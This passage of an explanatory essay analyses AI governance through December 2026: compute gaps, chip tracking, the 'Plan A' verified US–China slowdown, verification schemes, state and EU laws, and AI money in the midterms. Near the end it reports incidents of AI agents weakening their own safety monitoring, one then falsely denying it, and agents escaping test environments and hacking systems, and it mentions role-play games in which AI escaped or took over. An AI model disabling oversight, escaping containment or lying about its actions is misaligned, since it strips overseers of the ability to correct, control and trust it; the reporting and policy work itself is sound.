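where C is the compute used for training. More compute can't remove the 1.7, but each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the rest. The table applies their formula, setting this removable error to 100 for both developers at the start.

| Year | Small developer's error | Large developer's error | Gap |
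|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| 5 | 35 | 13 | 22 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gap is largest after about 3.3 years. By year 10 the large developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the small one, yet its advantage has more than halved, because it has little error left to remove. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the gap peaks after about ten years.

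The evidence for this pattern is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models had been catching up with the best ones on a test of general knowledge. But when they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for AI systems that learn from their own practice or from data that other systems produce, as many leading models now do. Such systems can acquire skills that human text doesn't contain, and may have much more left to learn.

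For a government trying to prevent a particular danger, the date when small developers reach the dangerous level matters more than the size of the gap. In the table, the small developer's error after ten years is about the same as the large developer's after five. The model therefore implies that governments and defenders would have a delay they can use, but could not keep permanent control through a few companies. Even a lasting gap would not prevent small developers from reaching the dangerous level if that level stays fixed.

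### How many chips governments could find

The argument that governments still have a lot of control is based mainly on where the chips are. The writer Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2040*, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Kokotajlo, the project's lead author, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres. The data centres' owners could declare this compute, and inspectors could ignore laptops and small servers. Alexander reports a separate estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly through sales records.

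Barnett agrees that most computing power is in relatively few places, but he thinks the number of missing chips matters more than their share. In a hypothetical world with 10 million advanced chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, more than he thinks a company needs to train a leading model. Having a high percentage of chips accounted for is reassuring only if the remainder is too small to be dangerous, and algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number of chips that would be dangerous.

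Barnett also writes that most AI chips are in American data centres, but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Smuggled chips are harder to trace because they leave few formal records. He doesn't say how many chips have been smuggled, so it is hard to judge how close smuggling has come to making restraint impossible.

Kokotajlo sees a different danger in smuggling, which is that China might want a deal but not know where all the chips in its territory are. American negotiators would hear that thousands of chips were missing and suspect a secret project, and the deal could fail even though both sides wanted it. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them. He says that, for a deal, China's ability to find its chips matters more than the United States' ability to find them.

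### A plan for a verified slowdown

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Its authors present it as a recommendation, and they expect superintelligence in 2030 if nobody acts on something like it. In the scenario, the United States and China postpone superintelligence to 2040 by these steps:

1. In 2029 the two countries agree to prevent an intelligence explosion. They stop new training runs for about six months while they install monitoring equipment.
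2. Each declares its chips and lets the other inspect them. Together they control the supply of new ones.
3. Training resumes in new data centres that publish their research methods and activity. Model weights and customers' conversations stay private.
4. Both countries raise the limit on AI's abilities at the same rate. Other countries join, and more companies catch up with the leaders.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches top human experts, and use it to work on alignment for as long as necessary.
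6. They allow superintelligence when they believe they can make it safe.

Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

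A plan that will probably never be carried out can still be worth working for. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% without the plan and 15% with it. Raising the chance that the plan is carried out by one percentage point cuts the overall risk by 0.01 × 35 = 0.35 points, which would be a very large effect if a small group could achieve it. For someone who thinks the risk is only 5% without the plan, the same work cuts the risk by at most 0.05 points, a seventh as much, before counting any harms or drawbacks of the plan.

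Alexander is as worried as Barnett about time running out. He argues that the deal has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, partly because arms agreements tend to collapse. Russia suspended participation in its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. He also reports an estimate that a secret project with the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. He thinks countries that don't trust each other will no longer be able to make such deals once people can train a dangerous model on equipment a university could own.

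Barnett and the AI Futures Project disagree, however, about research. Barnett would restrict research that improves general AI abilities, while Plan A would make the leading companies' methods public so outsiders could check them for danger. Publication helps inspectors, but it also gives a secret project ideas that nobody can take back. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese intelligence is probably stealing most of these ideas already. Plan A also aims to slow algorithmic progress and get most improvements from larger training runs.

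### What happens if the deal breaks down

Tom Davidson, who expected owners to keep control of aligned AI, objects to letting companies build so many chips during the slowdown. If the agreement collapsed, the companies could use all those chips at once. This is the overhang problem from the debate over the pause letter, but with chips accumulated over years. Kokotajlo accepts that work which would have taken a year before the deal might take a month after a collapse.

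Plan A proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy. Each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the other country. As a second safeguard, the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where a rival could seize them with less risk of starting a world war. Kokotajlo isn't committed to Mongolia and Canada specifically, and admits that governments may reject the idea.

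The threat may also become less believable as the plan succeeds. A country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, and in the scenario only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037. Most people would be living on payments funded by AI, which is a form of entrenchment in a plan meant to preserve control. A president would have to risk those payments to punish a violation that might turn out to be harmless. Kokotajlo concedes that a country could call the other's bluff this way, but thinks governments would still act if they were frightened enough.

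Davidson would limit the supply of chips but let algorithms improve. Companies that abandoned the deal would have to build more data centres before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. His main reservation is that people can destroy chips but can't uninvent algorithms, and Barnett compares the two in the same way. Davidson's version protects better than Plan A against a sudden collapse of the deal, but less well against a steady loss of control over small developers.

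About 100 role-playing exercises run by the AI Futures Project give some idea of how such a deal might go. In several, the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually only after an AI system had escaped, when it was too late. The ten or so exercises that began with both countries wanting Plan A went better on average. In roughly two of them, though, the players limited compute without finding out what companies were doing with it, and made little progress on safety. A new American government then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. These games can reveal problems in a plan, but the organisers chose the rules, so we can't use the results to estimate how often the plan would fail.

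### Whether the two countries would agree

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects responses from supporters and critics. One critic expected China to accept equality with the United States in AI, but not an agreement that kept it permanently behind. Plan A preserves an American lead in computing power, and American negotiators might refuse anything less. Kokotajlo thinks China will be more interested once it concludes that it can't catch up. He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because American leaders may think they are winning.

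The researcher Richard Ngo thought the plan emphasized a race with China too much and domestic politics too little. Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then ask China to do the same. For example, the United States could require its AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He believes they currently use perhaps half for research and training, and guesses that the rule might slow progress by 25% to 50%. Since Chinese companies copy many American methods, he expects the rule to slow them too.

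These are rough guesses, as Kokotajlo says, but the proposal has advantages over the full plan. A government could start without waiting for a foreign rival, and officials would need to check only how companies divided their computing power. The proposal would also give the United States something to show in later talks.

Soares would prefer a full shutdown to Plan A, though he calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He expects people who use AI to help with alignment work to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He hopes that attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to order a shutdown. Kokotajlo doubts a shutdown would last, but says he might support one if he became convinced that countries could keep such an agreement for decades.

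### How verification could raise leverage

Inspectors could enforce a crude pause in AI development today by visiting data centres and checking by touch that the chips were cold and switched off. But nobody could use those chips to serve customers during the pause, which would make it very expensive. Devices that let a chip run existing models but not train new ones would remove much of that cost.

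Kokotajlo estimates that a crash programme to build such a system would take six to eighteen months. Governments could make the change with little disruption if they required the equipment in new data centres beforehand. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly argues that research and policy now can make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security. He is less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Work on verification is therefore one of the clearest ways to increase leverage over AI before anyone agrees to use that leverage.

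The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also considers computing power one of the most promising things to check, because the most advanced AI depends on it. But governments now mostly have to trust what companies report. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company might use one to prove that a training run obeyed a limit while keeping its data secret. But a proof about one set of chips doesn't show that the company has no others, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden ones.

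How much checking is needed also depends on the rule. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the compute used for training, reveal too little to prevent secret AI development. More detailed inspection would catch more violations but might expose military or commercial secrets. The same worry helped defeat the Baruch Plan, although the United States and the Soviet Union later accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties. Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept similar inspections for AI today, but might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

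Better algorithms make cheating easier to attempt and harder to catch. Suppose inspectors and spies have a 20% chance each year of finding a secret project. If the project needs ten years to succeed, they have an 89% chance of finding it in time. If algorithmic progress cuts the time needed to two years, their chance falls to 36%, even with equally good tools.

Kokotajlo has a fair reply to critics who cite secret projects as a reason not to pursue a deal to slow AI development. If a small hidden group could reach superintelligence in two years, the large companies could probably do it in a few months, so an unregulated race would be even more dangerous than those critics think. He thinks this makes a slowdown more desirable, but it doesn't make one easier to enforce.

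### Whether the option is worth keeping

Barnett says governments should preserve the option of restraint even if they don't want to use it yet. Some of his proposals are nearly neutral between people who fear AI and people who don't. Reporting dangerous abilities, counting chips and protecting whistleblowers are fairly cheap, and would help with smaller problems too.

Other proposals have greater drawbacks. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large companies. That would keep the chips easy to find, but it would also give those companies more power, and he expects their influence to be one of the things that undermine restraint. He also wants new chips to work only while they report their location. A government could use that system against a dangerous secret project, but it could also use it to punish a company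 that had angered the president.

Barnett also lists public support for AI among the ways governments could lose the option to restrain it. But if people find AI useful and vote against restrictions, their government may still be able to restrain it, and voters may have decided that they don't want it to. Barnett thinks the risks of further development would probably outweigh the immediate downsides of restraint, but he doesn't argue for that here, and a reader who disagrees has less reason to worry about losing the option through public support.

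Some of Plan A's critics reject that premise. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the plan implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. The writer Ramez Naam thinks the threat is invented and calls the proposed controls a recipe for authoritarianism, though he accepts that they are meant to prevent it. He would support outside audits and more transparency. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok argues that safety has improved along with AI's abilities because customers want products they can control, and that governments shouldn't sacrifice property rights merely to gain time.

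Tabarrok's argument works best for faults that customers notice. It is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it has the power to resist correction, or for harm to people who never bought the product. Naam's objection is harder to answer, because controls strong enough to stop every dangerous training run would give governments unusual power over research and business. Plan A tries to limit that power by keeping regulation national and letting the public see what companies and governments are doing, but whether that would be enough depends on the governments that would run the controls.

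Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure whether AI will be a normal technology or lead to superintelligence by 2030. He suggests that people on both sides of that question agree beforehand on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. People who expect no such event would give up little by agreeing. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since AI development has already passed many old red lines. Mass unemployment is easy to measure, but by the time it arrived, companies might already have trained models whose deletion nobody could verify.

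## Money, public opinion and incidents in AI politics, 2025 to December 2026

A trigger for slowing AI development, like the one Buterin suggested, is useful only if politicians can still defy the industry when the trigger is met. If entrenchment is reducing politicians' leverage, AI laws should become weaker or harder to pass as the industry grows. The two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 are a fair test, since AI companies spent far more on their products in that time and began spending heavily on elections.

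### What the companies have at stake

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, including leases of up to 30 years, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes some items unrelated to AI. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) gave several causes, including fear that the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. A politician who proposes strict limits on AI now has to consider voters' savings as well as lobbyists.

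Lobbying totals are less informative. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta spent $6.5 million on lobbying and the US Chamber of Commerce nearly $18 million, according to Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill*, but those sums cover every subject the two lobbied on. A better measure of the industry's power is whether it got what it asked for.

### Attempts to override state laws

American states have written most of the country's AI rules. From 2016 to mid-2025, 43 states enacted 131 AI laws, according to The Markup (2025). Many AI companies would prefer a single national law and want Congress to stop states from making their own, which is known as pre-emption. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the ban was the top priority for Microsoft,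 Meta and other large technology companies. White House advisers also backed it.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on 1 July 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn had briefly agreed to a five-year version that exempted some laws, then became a lead sponsor of the amendment that removed it, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Inside Privacy noted that the opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. The vote was a heavy defeat for the companies, but it was weak evidence of support for measures against catastrophe, because Blackburn's objections were partly about children's online safety and consumer privacy, and many governors didn't want Washington to take away their powers.

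Supporters of blocking state AI laws tried again in December 2025 through the annual defence bill and failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and put states with "onerous" ones at risk of losing some federal broadband money, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends largely on the courts. The White House also directly pressured Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

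In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a national AI framework by the end of the year, Proskauer reported. The most serious bipartisan attempt came in June, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill. For three years, it would override state rules on how companies develop models but leave other state AI laws alone. In return, developers would have to meet transparency requirements and undergo outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

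The proposed freeze shrank from ten years to five and then to three, and the last version came with new federal duties. The industry's bargaining position seems to have weakened. But three years is a long time if AI progress is fast. A freeze that began in 2027 would last until 2030, well past mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) also sees lasting pressure to move authority from the states to Washington, regardless of what happened to the 2025 ban.

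The companies' own campaigners seem to believe that acting early gives them more influence. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead the largest industry-funded political group, Leading the Future, told CNBC that it was important to settle the rules urgently because "it is still the early innings of the technology". TechCrunch's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* reported that Nathan Leamer, who runs the group's advocacy arm, prefers a reactive approach to harm, in which companies move fast and courts deal with problems later. The group therefore wants Congress to act soon against state laws, but wants any action against AI companies to wait until problems arise.

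### What California and New York passed

California and New York passed laws on the most advanced AI models after SB 1047 failed. Newsom signed California's SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's legislature had by then passed the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train.

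| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 29 to 8 in the state senate, September 2025 | 58 to 1 in the senate and 119 to 22 in the assembly, June 2025 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report on each new model | Publish and follow a similar plan |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
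| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Neither law gives the state a general power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The New York legislature had voted for such a power, along with fines of up to $30 million, but Hochul agreed to sign the act only after its sponsors accepted changes that brought it close to California's law.

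California went from a veto to a law in one year, while the companies were getting richer, which can be taken as evidence that leverage over AI is rising. But both governors removed or refused the part that would have constrained companies most, so the same events can also support the view that leverage is falling. The laws suggest that an entrenched industry can accept disclosure rules and still block limits on what it may sell.

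### Delays in Europe

The European Union adopted its AI Act before the industry was so large, and has since postponed part of it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) describe in *Governing rapid technological change* as a deregulatory response to geopolitical competition. The EU moved the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products it already regulates to August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late.

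The rules for the largest general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Whether it will use these powers remains uncertain. The 29 European AI experts whom Ojanen and colleagues surveyed in 2024 broadly agreed that enforcement would matter more to the law's future than the law's exact scope. Delay or weak enforcement can make an early law ineffective even if its text barely changes.

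### Who paid for the midterm campaigns

The American midterms of November 2026 were the most direct test of the AI industry's political power, because companies and their investors openly spent money to influence who won. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates.

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million himself. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the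 Midterms* (2026) reports that the company has given millions more to a related nonprofit, on the condition that none of it pays for election campaigns. The fight was therefore partly between AI companies. Meta also paid for its own super PACs in Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

The industry's side raised much more than the safety groups. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had collected over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described safety groups as far behind. But the two sides had spent similar amounts on candidates. By July, Leading the Future's network had spent $24.7 million on them and Public First's had spent $20.8 million, according to technology writer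 Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed. All AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats by the end of the campaign, according to Stan.

These totals may be incomplete. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### The Bores primary

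More than a quarter of the AI money went to one Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Estimates of what Public First's side spent to support him range from about $13 million to $19 million, the figure in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

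Bores's defeat was a doubtful victory for the industry because of who beat him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a pause on building data centres. On election night he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from them. He was also the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. A lawyer at Encode AI, a safety group, noted that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and thought the backlash had nearly carried him to Congress. The lawyer has an interest in believing that, but Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result.

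Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that the industry's political spending is partly meant to show other politicians what happens to people who push for AI rules without the industry's agreement. If this works, its main effect would be to keep bills from being introduced, which wouldn't show up in election results. At least one target, the Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, was not deterred. He ignored White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI money in his campaign and won his June contest for the state senate.

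### Contested and safe seats

Super PACs can inflate their win rates by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. The largest cryptocurrency network claimed that its side had won about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

AI groups almost entirely avoided competitive seats in the autumn. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Companies and their executives also gave directly to candidates in safe seats, including about $109,000 to the Republican leader of the House and $104,000 to the Democratic leader, according to Citation Needed. Such donations may buy access whichever party wins, but they don't show whether money can change an election.

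The contested races are more useful. The table uses the results that White (2026) listed the morning after the vote in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, but it excludes the crypto money.

| Group | Contested races and AI spending | Races its side won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | South Carolina Senate ($4.1 million), North Carolina 1st ($0.5 million, in the primary) | 0 of 2 |
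| Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Michigan Senate ($1 million), Maine Senate ($0.8 million), Iowa Senate ($0.2 million), Kansas Senate ($0.1 million) | 0 of 4 |
| Public First | Alabama 2nd ($1 million, in the primary), Colorado 8th ($0.6 million), Nebraska Senate ($0.3 million, in the primary) | 2 of 3 |
| Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation | North Carolina 1st ($0.6 million) | 1 of 1 |

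The results mostly reflect a good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress, rather than voters punishing the industry and rewarding its critics. Republicans lost eight of these nine races, winning only in Nebraska. The two groups at the top of the table had backed Republicans in all of their races, and Public First's only losing candidate was also a Republican.

They also don't show that the industry's money has no influence. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. But $79 million is less than 0.003% of the $3 trillion that the five companies have committed. The companies could afford to spend a hundred times as much next time, or to spend it on something more effective than advertisements.

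### What voters were angry about

Voters were clearest about data centres, which they rejected or restricted in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by an average margin of 49 points according to Fortune. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in important races. In South Carolina, the winner had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline".

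Somebody who dislikes a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills may be happy for a company to build it in another state, and hasn't taken a position on limits on training compute. Opposition to data centres doesn't always decide elections, either. A Utah congressman won his primary against a challenger who had attacked his position on a huge data centre project. The Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* describes a Missouri county race won by a candidate who had criticised how officials communicated with residents about a project, which is an even narrower complaint than noise or electricity bills.

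Rogelberg reports that in March 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but that a survey of more than 6,000 people ranked AI 29th among 39 issues, even though its importance had risen more than any other issue's. Officials felt free to ignore voters' concerns about AI, perhaps because those concerns didn't change votes. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass nothing on AI before the election, except possibly a weak measure on electricity costs.

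### How a warning shot is supposed to work

Advocates who can't win a majority in ordinary times may hope for a warning shot. The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why a shock sometimes leads to a law and often doesn't. Officials have to see a problem, someone has to have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood has to favour action. These usually develop separately, but when they come together, a "policy window" opens briefly, and people who have already drafted a bill can get it passed. The window closes when attention moves elsewhere or when officials feel they have done something, even if it was the wrong thing.

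In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied shocks he called "focusing events". These are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or show that greater harm is possible, and the public learns about them at about the same time as officials. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress took less than 18 months to pass an oil spill law that it had argued over for more than a decade. Birkland found that organised groups made a large difference to what followed such events. After each earthquake, a community of scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation. Hurricanes had few such advocates and led mostly to more disaster relief. Nuclear accidents had organised groups on both sides, which blocked each other.

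AI now also has organised groups with money on both sides, which makes the nuclear comparison the worrying one. A serious AI accident might both give safety groups their best chance in years and prompt the largest industry campaign so far.

### Whether to let accidents happen

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne worry that ordinary safety work reduces accidents that could frighten the public, and so lowers the chance of a ban on research that makes AI more capable. They suggest it might be better to put less effort into preventing accidents and more into using them to win support for a ban.

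The philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred object on ethical grounds in *Automation and Its Discontents*. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They say Cappelen and his co-authors give no argument that this is permissible.

Sterri and Skjelbred's practical objections are just as strong. Companies can describe a small accident as a fault they have fixed, while a very large one may come too late. The most dangerous systems might also behave well beforehand and give no warning. They also note that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will struggle to use it to promote safety, because nobody will trust them.

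Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger about lost jobs instead. Job losses are harder to dismiss as a glitch, and labour unions have more members than AI safety groups. But the plan has most of the same problems as relying on accidents. It depends on workers losing jobs quickly, because governments could calm them with small concessions if the change were slow. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that this could mean opposing measures that protect workers, and even speeding up automation in the short run. They also admit that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, and that the strategy might fail if the public found out about it.

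A simpler way to get more warnings is to make companies report the accidents they already have. Suppose companies have ten incidents a year and officials hear about two. If better precautions cut the total to five and a reporting law means that officials hear about four, they get twice as many warnings even though there is half as much harm. The trade-off that worries Cappelen and his co-authors is real only if the number of accidents matters more than the number people hear about.

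### The incidents of 2026

There were many warnings in the past year. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later the company described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

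These incidents were weak focusing events by Birkland's definition. They harmed few people and left nothing to photograph, and the public learned of them months later, in batches, at times OpenAI chose. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal came closest to being a strong focusing event. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Albanese called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". It opened what Kingdon calls a policy window, although the harm was small.

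Other governments have mostly made statements. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, in a speech published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will promote the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Burnham indicated that the compact's principles should come before any British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order may be a mistake, because a country can pass its own law without other countries' consent.

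The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September, with a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting President Xi in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary added that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks contained such an agreement.

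| Response | Position in early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | The Commission plans to open them as soon as December | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Australian reporting duties and regulator | The government has accepted the plan, and a bill is due in 2027 | None until parliament passes it |
| Manchester Compact | Britain has proposed it | None |
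| US–China guardrails | Both leaders have spoken in favour of human control | None |

The European investigations would concern agents that escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. Fines could reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission might lose, because some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers tests of unreleased models. But it can respond within months only because European lawmakers wrote the act before any of this happened, whereas Australia had no such law to use. Frances Kelsey could likewise refuse to approve thalidomide in the United States because of a law from 1938.

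### Whether fear of catastrophe helps the industry

Some critics think this whole discussion benefits AI companies. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI executives, who talk about the end of civilisation, with tobacco firms, which asked for more research whenever they faced regulation. Kayser-Bril argues that such talk makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor, and suggests that only the people who built such powerful systems can control them. He also notes that Musk and other executives who called for a pause in 2023 did not pause. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised its voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

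The European delays give this argument some support that Kayser-Bril doesn't mention. The EU postponed rules that were largely about present harms, such as unfair hiring, while its rules about catastrophic risks from large models went ahead. Late technical standards explain part of the difference, but people whom hiring systems treat unfairly will still wait sixteen months longer for the rules to apply.

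Kayser-Bril's argument describes the industry's motives in 2023 better than in 2026. If fear of catastrophe helped AI companies in general, the investors behind Leading the Future would have had no reason to spend $8 million against a man known for a law on catastrophic risk. Anthropic fits the argument better, since it talks about extreme dangers and pays for campaigns on them, and critics have suggested that the policies it supports would benefit its business. But a warning can be true even if it benefits the company that gives it. Lawmakers can guard against being used by preferring rules that let outsiders check the companies over rules that rely on the companies' judgement.

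### Political will against the capacity to act

A law reduces danger only if it passes and is still effective by then. Suppose a strict law has a 10% chance of passing today and would remove 60% of some danger, an expected reduction of 6%. Suppose also that in two years the same law would remove only 30%, because companies will be more entrenched and dangerous models will take less computing power to build. The expected reduction would then be 9% if public concern had raised the chance of passing to 30%, but only 4.5% if the chance had risen to 15%. Because the law's effectiveness halves in this example, its chance of passing must at least double to keep the expected reduction from falling.

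Whether influence over AI declines with time depends on the policy. Influence over disclosure has probably grown since 2024. Public support for it has risen quickly, and reporting rules would work nearly as well now as they would have then, because a few large companies still train the most capable models. Communities have also gained influence over data centres, since they have the votes and can refuse planning permission, although companies can build elsewhere. The case that influence is declining is strongest for limits on training or release, because no election or vote in 2025 or 2026 showed a comparable rise in support for them, and algorithmic progress keeps making them harder to enforce.

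Congress may soon have a policy window for AI legislation. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found more lawmakers willing to regulate AI development, and several senior Democrats told Courier Newsroom in late 2025 that a national AI standard would be a first-year priority if they won the House. They have since won it, but any legislation will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Voters have also told them much more clearly what they want done about electricity bills than about dangerous models. Congress could pass a law on data centres in 2027, consider AI dealt with, and not return to the subject for years.
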